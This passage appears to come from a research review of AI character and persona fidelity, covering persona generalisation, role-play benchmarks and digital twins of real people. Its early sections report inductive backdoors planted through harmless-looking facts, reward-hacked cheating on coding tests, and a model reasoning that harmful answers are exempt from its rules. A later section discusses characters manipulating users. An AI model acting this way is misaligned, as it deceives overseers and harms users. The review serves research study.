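*Story Imprinting* argues that these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people called John and Alex gives no direct evidence about the assistant, yet training on it changes the assistant. The quirks are also arbitrary. Hardly anyone in the pretraining text responds to "don't" by talking about bees, so the training is unlikely to have selected an existing persona who does. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the model matches internal states. It learns to talk about bees when in a certain state, roughly that of a helpful speaker who has just heard "don't", and an ordinary chat can produce a state similar enough to trigger the same response.

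Defenders of the persona selection model could reply that evidence about people who resemble the assistant is evidence about the assistant. If every helpful librarian in a town collects stamps, it's reasonable to expect the same of a helpful librarian who has just moved there. They could add that, under the persona selection model, the evidence doesn't have to be the assistant's own replies, as the Pangolin experiment shows, and that later training refines a persona as well as selecting one, so the persona can have new habits. The affinity effect seems to support them, because it suggests that the language model represents the assistant as one character among others.

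This is a good reply, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. The saboteur in the stories was also helpful and honest until the insult. If the assistant can pick up any quirk from any character who resembles it, we can't predict how it will react to a user's insult just from knowing that its persona is helpful and honest.

### Traits that nobody specified

The experimenters put the quirks in those stories on purpose, but training can also install traits that appear in none of the examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a person's life and tastes. Each fact could apply to many people, but together they matched one notorious dictator. The model began to respond as him and expressed harmful views on subjects the facts didn't mention. In another of the paper's experiments,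 which Marks and colleagues cite, training on old-fashioned names for birds led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

Combining facts narrows the possibilities quickly. If each fact is true of one person in ten, and the facts are independent, ten together are true of one person in ten billion. A developer who checks the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The same inference could help someone who wants a model to play a famous character. A model trained on examples that mention a violin, a Persian slipper full of tobacco and rooms in Baker Street would probably supply the rest of Holmes, although some details might come from television adaptations instead of the original stories.

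In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI describes a milder case from its own products. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors involving creatures, and goblins then began to turn up outside that personality too. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so a third of the mentions came from outside it.

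Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when a habit stays with the persona that learned it. They trained two small open models to mention goblins, flatter the user, shorten their reasoning or cheat on coding tests. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which gives 120 trained models. They measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

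A high score means that the habit stayed with the prompt it was learned under. Habits spread less when their prompts had moved the model's activations further from those of the default assistant before training. The correlations were 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether closeness to the default assistant causes the spread by training a model with a playful prompt to respond more like that assistant. When they then taught it flattery under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the extra step, so the flattery spread more. By this reasoning, Voldemort's habits should be easier to confine to his persona than a courteous butler's, because the butler is more like the default assistant. They also limited the damage by penalising changes to a chosen reference persona during training. When they rewarded a model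 for solving problems, this penalty cut its cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, while the model still got better at the problems.

Researchers have had some success in predicting how far a persona will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often trained models showed a persona in situations like those in training and in new ones. After a standard statistical rescaling, the two rates often fell on a straight line. A developer could use such a line to estimate how widely a trait will appear, but would first have to know that the trait exists. OpenAI, for example, had no reason to count mentions of goblins until people noticed them. The study also found that an unsafe persona spread more when training changed only the model's earlier layers.

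### Training after the character is in place

Developers usually keep training a model after giving it a character, and the later training may reward different behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied a case where the two directly conflict. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules. The three serious rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses, which made it easy to measure whether the model had learned the character. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on sample answers that followed them, and then with rewards from a model judge. By the end, the model almost always chose the right cheese.

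They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests looked like maths problems. After 60 rounds, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a separate test, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 rounds there was almost no difference between them. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65%. The resistance doesn't seem to have come from the constitution's rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was about as resistant.

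The models differed in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, this reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example that a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. The constitution still affected what the models wrote, but it no longer stopped them from giving harmful answers. Showing the model the rules again didn't bring harmful answers down to anywhere near their earlier level.

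Some other parts of the character lasted better. The taste in cheese mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training didn't oppose it. When the researchers instead rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on them. But on written tasks unlike those in training, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

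Khursheed and colleagues tested one model at one size, with deliberately artificial rewards. The earlier studies they review reached different results on whether a trained character lasts. In some, it survived further training, but in one, a small amount of conflicting data erased it. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that it survived because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

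A maker could create this kind of conflict by accident. Suppose someone trains a model to be Holmes and then, because users complain that he is rude, trains it further on the replies they rate highly. The further training rewards the model for being nice. If it behaves like the models in this study, it may keep Holmes's taste in tobacco but lose his contempt for Dupin, and its reasoning may include an argument that the real Holmes would have praised Dupin.

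## How the underlying model limits what its characters do

Suppose a chatbot playing Dr Watson comforts a frightened client. The character card describes Watson as kind, so the reply is in character. But the default assistant would have comforted the client too, perhaps in much the same words. To check the third premise, that a model acts on its persona, a tester has to know what the model would have done without one.

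Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, made that comparison at thousands of decisions in 40 stories. (They are a different team from the one behind *DynSess*.)

### Replaying a story from the middle

Twenty of the stories are English short stories that magazines published in 2026, and the other twenty are unpublished Chinese drama scripts. The researchers kept only stories that none of the tested models could recognise or continue. Each story then went through these steps:

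1. A model chose a freeze point, roughly 50% to 70% of the way through, and wrote a card for each main character from the text before it. Each card includes the character's past, and a separate note gives its motivation.
2. One model played all the main characters from that point on, without seeing how the author had continued.
3. Other models, the same ones in every replay, worked out the consequences of each action, played the minor characters and decided when the story was over. None of them directed the plot.
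4. A model judge picked out the decisions that had consequences, such as whether to forgive someone or steal something.
5. For each decision, the software ran the character's turn again without the persona.

The last step replaced the character's profile with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and removed its relationships and motivation. The character kept its name, location and memories of events, and the replay up to that moment stayed the same. Six models each played all 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays and 3,846 decisions.

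### One decision and its four possible outcomes

The judge placed every action on a five-point scale:

| Label | The character |
|---|---|
| Yield | gives way |
| Hold | waits or avoids acting |
| Press | pursues a goal by ordinary means |
| Oppose | openly refuses, challenges or accuses someone |
| Cross | uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

To work out the persona's range, the judge read the card and the situation without seeing the action. It chose the best-fitting label, plus one neighbouring label if the card clearly supported that too. It then labelled the actions taken with and without the persona, without being told which was which.

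In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, want their payment so that they can leave the manor of Lady Isolde. She orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's card puts loyalty to a companion above his own comfort, so the judge's range contained only "oppose". With the card, GPT-5.5 had Caspar refuse to leave Nell. Without it, the same model had him walk towards his room while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". The first row below shows what happened, and the other three are invented alternatives.

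| With the card | Without the card | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses (oppose) | Goes along, looking for exits (press) | In character, and the card made a difference |
| Refuses (oppose) | Refuses (oppose) | In character, but no visible effect of the card |
| Goes along (press) | Goes along (press) | Out of character, same as the model's default |
| Stands and waits (hold) | Goes along (press) | Out of character, but not the default either |

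The study's two main measures come from counting these outcomes:

adherence = decisions within the persona's range ÷ all decisions

efficacy = decisions within the range whose label differs from the one without the persona ÷ all decisions.

Caspar's refusal counts towards both. If he had also refused without the card, it would count towards adherence only.

### What the card adds

The results cover 2,824 decisions, because Zhang and colleagues left out characters who had failed an interview about their persona.

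| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% |

GPT-5.5's adherence of 0.86 overstates how much it acts on its cards. The last column shows the adherence each model would have had without the cards, which for GPT-5.5 is 0.74. The cards therefore raised its score by 12 points, and Gemini's by only 2. They mattered more at decisions where the model's default fell outside the persona's range. In those cases, five of the models followed the persona 54% to 68% of the time, and Gemini did so 36% of the time.

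Efficacy probably understates the card's influence, because when the software removed Caspar's card, the model could still read 12 rounds of Caspar acting in character and continue the pattern. Zhang and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, the share of decisions the card changed lies between efficacy and adherence. For GPT-5.5, that is between 17% and 86%. The first assumption is that whenever the card changes an action, the new action is within the persona's range. The second is that if the card had no influence, running the turn again without it would give the same label. The second assumption could fail by chance, since the model picks its words partly at random.

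The scale is also too coarse to capture much of what makes a character distinctive. The label "press" would cover both Holmes crawling across a carpet with a magnifying glass and a polite assistant asking the neighbours a few questions. It was the label that best fitted the card in 53% of decisions. A card could therefore transform how a character does something without increasing the card's efficacy.

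It is also not always clear which label a card supports. When the three authors who checked the judge labelled 300 decisions themselves, their agreement on the best label was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their majority was 0.54. On a subsample chosen to include many disagreements between card and default, efficacy was 0.18 using the human labels and 0.25 using the judge's. The judge may therefore have overestimated efficacy, which would counter the underestimate from reusing the story so far. The judge, a DeepSeek model, produced all the scores, and one of the six models it scored was also from DeepSeek.

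A maker can apply the method with little effort by sending a chatbot the same test messages with and without its character card. If the replies to a message are alike, that message is a poor test of the card, even if the chatbot answered well.

### What characters say and what they do

At five points in each replay, the researchers interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 for every model, and the typical character's scores didn't decline.

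Lady Isolde shows that affirming a character's traits in interviews doesn't guarantee acting on them. Her card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 plays her, she affirms this in every interview and scores 100 for traits each time. Yet at a decision where the card supports force, she makes a more cautious choice, and the model does the same without her card. This is only one decision, and she isn't always so mild. In the GPT-5.5 replay, she keeps the front door shut and withholds her visitors' pay until they obey.

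Zhang and colleagues offer a simple formula for how this could happen:

P(action | persona, story so far) ∝ persona's support for the action × model's willingness to produce it.

Suppose Isolde's card supports force nine times as strongly as waiting. If the model's own tendencies toward the two are equal, she uses force 90% of the time. If its tendency toward waiting is nine times as strong, she uses force half the time. If it has no tendency to produce force, no card can make her use it. The model may still have her describe her ruthlessness in an interview, because that is a different action. These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't test the formula.

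Across all characters, interview scores for traits had almost no relationship with efficacy (rank correlations from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model). These correlations are weaker evidence against interviews than they seem, because Watson could score 100 in every interview and act perfectly in character but still have an efficacy of zero if the default assistant would have made the same choices. Adherence is a fairer comparison, but interviews predicted it poorly too. With four of the six models, characters who failed the interview stage acted within their range at least as often as those who passed. They did so less often with GPT-5.5 (77% of the time, compared with 86%) and with DeepSeek, where the gap was smaller.

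*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap using a money game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to give back. The researchers asked three models how attributes such as age would affect the amount people sent, then had the models play people with those attributes.

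The researchers also put a belief about these effects into the prompt and measured how well the amounts followed it. When the belief was the model's own, the rank correlation was 0.80 for one Llama model and 1.00 for another, but about zero for Gemma 2. When they altered the belief slightly, the correlations for the two Llama models fell to 0.30 and −0.14, while Gemma 2's stayed close to zero (0.08). In a longer version of the game, the models tended to predict their own moves less accurately the further ahead those moves were.

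An altered belief is a bit like a card that departs from the model's default, so these results suggest such a card may have little effect. But the beliefs were about groups, and it isn't obvious how one 70-year-old should act on a claim about 70-year-olds in general. All three models are also old and fairly small.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, compared what simulated people said in short surveys with how they later behaved in conversation. Across nine open models, the conversations fitted the survey answers in broad trends but not in more detailed tests.

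### Whether the model sets a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. Their main decision-level evidence comes from cases where "cross" was the label that best fitted the card. Characters took a weaker action in 20% of these cases. GPT-5.5 was the most cautious, following the card in 64% of them, compared with 79% to 87% for the other five models.

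The figures for the other labels complicate this conclusion. The last column below is 100% minus the study's figures for matching and weaker actions.

| Label that best fits the card | Weaker action | Matching action | Stronger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Hold | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| Press | 3% | 86% | 11% |
| Oppose | 8% | 85% | 7% |
| Cross | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Characters whose card supported giving way failed to do so a third of the time, more often than characters whose card supported crossing a line failed to cross it. Weighted by how common each label was, actions were weaker than the card supported in about 7% of decisions and stronger in about 10%. Some of this pattern comes from the scale, since mistakes at either end can only be towards the middle. But the pattern looks more like a pull towards the middle, where characters keep pursuing their goals by ordinary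 means, than a limit on how strongly they act.

The models' defaults lean towards caution. Without the persona, the models chose weaker actions than the card supported in about one decision in six and stronger actions in about one in ten. The card seems to correct most of the excess caution but leave the excess boldness unchanged.

The stories as a whole provide more striking evidence. The judge rated how close each story's central tension was to being settled, from 1 to 7. By the end, 39 of the 40 originals scored at least 6, but only 44 of the 240 replays did. The gap is slightly wider between two figures that measure different things: only 7 of the replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the originals resolved their central tension.

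Nearly half the replays (118) stalled, and another 102 reached their limit while the story was still moving. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that will save her cousin, and she is engaged two years later. In the replays with all six models, she neither accepts nor refuses the deal.

Several things besides the models' caution could produce endings like these:

- The instructions to the characters list hesitation and waiting among the acceptable responses, and add "Never add drama for its own sake."
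- The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the world in every replay, and the researchers never replaced it with another. If it tends to slow events down, all six sets of replays would stall.
- An author is working towards an ending. Six human actors improvising without a plot might stall as well, and there were no human replays to compare.

These explanations cast more doubt on the findings about stories than on those about decisions, because the instructions and the world are the same whether or not a character has its card. But the model running the world also affects which decisions the character faces.

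In another forty replays, GPT-5.5 never saw the cards, which helps to separate their effect from the model's default behaviour. None of these replays ended with a goal achieved, and the central tension was even further from being settled than with the cards. So the cards moved the stories towards a resolution, but not nearly far enough. The study tested only personas in the prompt. A character trained into the weights might have a different limit, since training also changes the model's default behaviour.

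### Playing the villain

"Cross" covers hiding an important fact as well as stabbing someone, so an 80% match is weak evidence of how well models portray serious wickedness. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. A model judge started at 5 points and deducted for inconsistencies with the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop is between flawed characters and egoists, which suggests that ordinary selfishness is already difficult for models to portray.

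A villain can become more aggressive, rather than gentler, and still be less faithful to the character. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve confronts Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6 had the two probe each other for weaknesses. Among villains, "deceitful" characters lost more marks than "cruel" ones (3.54 against 3.33).

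Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages lying and manipulation. Some of their own figures don't fit that explanation, because nobody trains models to avoid loyalty. Loyal villains lost even more marks (3.74), though there were only 23 of them, and loyal moral paragons lost 3.43.

Comparing one model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence about the cause. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, testing the open model OLMo 3.1 before and after preference training, which favours the replies people prefer. On the CoSER test's 100-point scale, fidelity rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell for immoral characters, from 13.4 to 7.0. The gap widened from 2.4 points to 9.7. Immoral characters improved in other respects, and their overall average rose.

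Jun and colleagues also tested five models on 211 characters. Immoral characters scored lower with all five, while whether a character was famous or newly invented made little consistent difference. When the researchers rewrote moral characters as immoral ones, scores fell by as much as 22 points. The problem was worst in the characters' motivations, especially their goals and morals, and mildest in personality traits such as extraversion, so a model may get a villain's manner right but the motives wrong.

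Telling a small model, Qwen3-8B, more firmly to stay in character barely helped its immoral characters and made its moral ones worse. A more successful method runs the model twice for each token, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. It then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = score with full profile + (score with full profile − score with cleaned profile).

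This method raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity for immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4. It requires access to the model's token scores, so someone who can only write a character card can't use it.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, report a related effect for ordinary jobs, but their evidence is weaker. They gave 17 models about 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ethical ones. The share of choices that followed the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning two small models on such dilemmas raised their shares. However, GPT-4o wrote the role's values specifically to oppose the ethical ones. One dilemma asks a trade compliance officer whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Reporting it is part of the officer's job, and it counts as unfaithful to the role only because of the values GPT-4o invented.

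### Whether a softened villain is a fault

Yi and colleagues consider it a failure of fidelity when a model softens a villain. They think the problem extends beyond fiction, because a model that can't portray deceit or selfishness is also less useful in social science and education. They want training that distinguishes causing harm from depicting it.

The need for safeguards is clearest on platforms that have few of them. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 questions meant to draw out harmful answers to characters on 16 platforms. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Many of these platforms fine-tune their models for less restricted conversation, so the caution in the ANIMASK replays is not a fixed property of language models. On half the platforms, the most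 popular characters were significantly less safe than a random selection, so companies have a reason not to intervene. Wei and colleagues still don't want every unsafe conversation removed, and accept that a world of only good characters would lack depth.

A villain who behaves better than the source text supports is unfaithful, even if there is an excellent reason for it. But many safeguards don't reduce fidelity at all. Professor Moriarty can faithfully plan a bank robbery without telling the user how to open a particular safe, because Conan Doyle never gave his readers working instructions. Jun and colleagues found that their method for making villains more faithful kept the share of lines flagged as unsafe below 0.7%, although the share roughly doubled for immoral characters.

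Manipulation is harder to make safe. In the replays and the villain tests, characters manipulate each other, but in a chat the other party is usually the user. A faithful Moriarty would find and exploit the weaknesses of a real person. Jun and colleagues checked individual lines between characters and acknowledge that this misses persuasion that builds up over a long conversation. When the target is a user, the safeguard seems worth the loss of fidelity. The maker should still tell users about it, so that they don't mistake a considerate Moriarty for the one in the books.

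## Fidelity to a real person

Conan Doyle never described Holmes's mother, so a chatbot that invents one contradicts nothing. Suppose someone builds a chatbot of Anna, a retired nurse, from twenty years of her emails, and it tells a user that her mother was severe and taught her chess. The emails may not describe her mother either, but Anna had one, and she can say that the reply is false.

A real person therefore gives testers an answer that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the source text. A chatbot can also be faithful to that text but inaccurate about the person. The chess-playing mother is consistent with the emails but still wrong. This makes the first premise harder to satisfy, because many questions about Anna have a right answer that her emails don't contain.

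Anna also changes. Her emails from 2006 may express opinions she has since dropped, and she might answer the same question differently two weeks apart. An unfaithful Holmes chatbot annoys his fans, but an unfaithful chatbot of Anna could damage her reputation, and a very faithful one could reveal her secrets.

### Four goals for a digital twin

A digital twin is a copy of one real person. A pollster, an office worker who wants help with email and a grieving son want different things from a digital twin, and it can meet the needs of one while failing to meet those of the others.

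| Goal | Usual test | How a poor copy can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Match a population | Compare the average of many twins with the average of many people | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| Match one person's answers | Compare the twin's answers with that person's own | Most people give the common answer |
| Pass as the person in conversation | Ask friends to pick out the real one | Nothing distinctive comes up |
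| Satisfy people who knew the person | Ask them how it felt | A kind reply would please almost anyone |

### Matching survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The survey covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. A model read each person's interview transcript and answered 150 of the survey's questions as that person.

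Even the participants matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. It would be unfair to expect more of a twin, so researchers often normalise its score:

normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ the person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

Suppose Anna answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. A twin that scored 1 would match her original answers as often as she did herself, but it would still get 20 of them wrong.

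Kinzinger and Hartmann note in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) that an earlier version of the study reported normalised scores of 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.74 for twins that had only demographic facts such as age, race and region. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below is each average divided by 79.5%, which may differ slightly from the result of normalising person by person.

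| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The first row shows why normalised scores can mislead. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75, even though it uses no information about any individual. A more informative scale would put that method at 0 and the participants' own consistency at 1. On that scale, twins given demographic facts score 0.05, those given interviews score 0.50, and those given both interviews and survey answers score 0.67. This is real progress, but the normalised score of 0.92 makes it look greater than it is.

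The paragraph people wrote about themselves is the nearest thing here to a short character card, and it was almost no help. Its length is probably only part of the reason. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words on average, the twins still scored 67.1%. An interviewer asks about things people might leave out when describing themselves, such as whether they or anyone close to them has been arrested. Reducing the interviews to bullet points lowered the score by less than one percentage point, so what people said mattered far more for this purpose than how they said it.

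None of this extra material helped the twins predict decisions about real money. In five economic games, one of which asks a player how much to share with someone else, the twins with both interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 for twins with demographic facts, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks, so more accurate predictions were possible. A two-hour interview may show how Anna feels about the government but not how much she would give a stranger.

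### How an accurate twin can fail to be anyone in particular

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much less encouraging results. Their twins had access to one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They measured accuracy by closeness:

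accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale).

If Anna answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. A separate correlation for each outcome shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
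| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.20 it is still weak.

Accuracy can be high even when the twins capture nothing individual. In an invented example, ten people rate their own sociability from 1 to 5. Eight choose 3, a hermit chooses 1 and a party-lover chooses 5. If every twin answers 3, the average error is 0.4 points and the accuracy is 0.90. But the twins are all identical, and they are wrong about the hermit and the party-lover, the two people whose sociability is most distinctive.

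Real data show a similar pattern. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as those people. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of a trait's range. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't steadily reduce the error. All four models, GPT-4 and three open ones, are now old, so current models may infer more from the same posts.

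Shin and colleagues found the opposite with one-line personas, which GPT-4o played well when they were high in a trait and badly when they were moderate. The two results are compatible if a model overdoes extroversion when told "you are extroverted" but hedges when it has to infer from someone's posts whether they are extroverted. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's trait scores instead of posts, and GPT-4 turned these into consistent answers more clearly than the other models did.

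Hedging would also explain why twins in the study by Peng and colleagues varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer the model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the real person's answer (0.252 away). The twins weren't especially good at matching the population either, since their average answer missed the average human answer by about as much as a survey of ten people would.

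Some studies report much higher correlations because they calculate them differently. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that most correlations were below 0.30 when calculated across people on a single question, but medium to large when calculated across one person's answers to several questions. A twin can do well on the second measure with general knowledge alone. If nearly everyone cares more about their family than about local politics, a twin that rates family higher will track most people's answers, not just those of the person it is modelled on.

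The twins also answered more accurately than people do. When asked in that study to estimate the number of countries in Africa, twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whereas real people mostly guess. This is a knowledge boundary problem like Lestrade's, except that the maker can't consult a novel to find out what Anna has never learned. The twins' choices were also more sensible than people's. When offered a vaccine with risks of its own, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins on five of the models.

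### Questions near the source text and far from it

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison between twins and the underlying model. Twins given demographic facts agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75% of the time, and with their own person 61% of the time. The result was the opposite for twins given interviews and survey answers, which agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time.

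A better model may explain some of the disagreement, since most of Peng and colleagues' results come from GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5. But they also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was only 0.23.

The questions probably matter more. The interviews contained the direct answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The 19 new studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms and online advertising, which a person's earlier answers may not have addressed. The economic games support this explanation, since the same model with the same interviews did no better on them than a guess at the average. As with Holmes and the smartphone, the further a question is from the source text, the less the text determines the answer. Unlike Holmes, though, Anna has an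 actual opinion of hiring algorithms, so a twin that makes up a plausible one can be wrong.

Another test of questions close to the source used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households for 41 years. In June 2026, Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants from their past answers and tested the twins on 183 questions withheld from them. The best accuracy, measured by closeness as in the Funhouse Mirrors study, was 78.8%, only about four points higher than in that study. The best correlation was 0.59, three times as high. The panel covers work, family, household equipment and similar subjects, where one answer often narrows down another. For example, someone without a job is unlikely to report a long commute.

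They also found that, with all the available data, all three models produced more accurate twins when given a person's past answers as a dialogue than when given a written summary of the person. Letting the model reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. The most informative three quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit, so a maker could leave out the rest to save money.

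### Passing as the person in conversation

A twin that predicts Anna's survey answers may sound nothing like her. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both opinions and everyday chat using more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They put 60 questions to the volunteer and to five versions of a small open model. Judges then ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had seen only a basic profile.

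The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but the strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real reply, by a margin too large to be chance. A stranger can judge only whether a reply suits someone with that education and job, and a model can write such a reply while knowing little else about the person. This is a concern for anyone who tests a chatbot of a historical figure such as Cleopatra on the public, because no one alive knew her.

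The five versions used the messages in different ways. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where short replies and informal phrasing matter. Retrieval and a related memory system helped more with opinions. Combinations did best, with fine-tuning plus retrieval beating retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones. The version with fine-tuning alone may have got the casual tone right, but it gave no preference, replying, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?"

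Adding older messages brought the wording closer to the volunteer's until the archive went back about eight years. Beyond that, the match levelled off and then slipped a little. Guo and colleagues suggest that the oldest messages may be out of date. A maker who wants to capture Anna as she is now might therefore do better to leave out some of her oldest messages.

### The Personal Imitation Game

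The volunteer's friends could spot the imitations, but that doesn't show how well a person would have imitated the volunteer. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) added human impersonators. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, the target and an impersonator. In the all-human version, the three know each other. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid unrelated personal questions.

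The AI system imitated the study's lead author. Its prompt contained his 2,400-word autobiography, his results on a personality test, notes on his writing style and 50 passages retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, without fine-tuning. Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

| Players | Result |
|---|---|
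| A real person against a friend imitating them | Judges found the real person in 17 of 30 rounds |
| The system against a friend imitating the author | Judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds |
| The author against the system | Judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds |

All of these results could be due to chance. If the judges had guessed at random, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen about 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time. So the study doesn't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is less convincing than the author himself. It doesn't show that the system is as convincing as the author either, because the results are consistent with friends choosing him anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The author was also handling two chats at once, and the judges had already encountered the system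 in an earlier round.

In the all-human rounds, which used a separate group of participants, people who knew each other well found the real person only 57% of the time. If people can't tell Anna from a friend pretending to be Anna after ten minutes of conversation about an elephant, a chatbot that passes the same test could be as unlike her as her friend is. A longer conversation that allowed personal questions would test fidelity better.

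The judges' comments suggest that the system had learned the author's habits but overdid them. It used the same greeting three times and too many emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, although he tends to say it at the end. It also didn't respond when a judge called the players incompetent, and the judge said that the real author would have pushed back. The lack of pushback looks like the default assistant's agreeableness, but the prompt also told the system to stay on topic, which may have discouraged disagreement.

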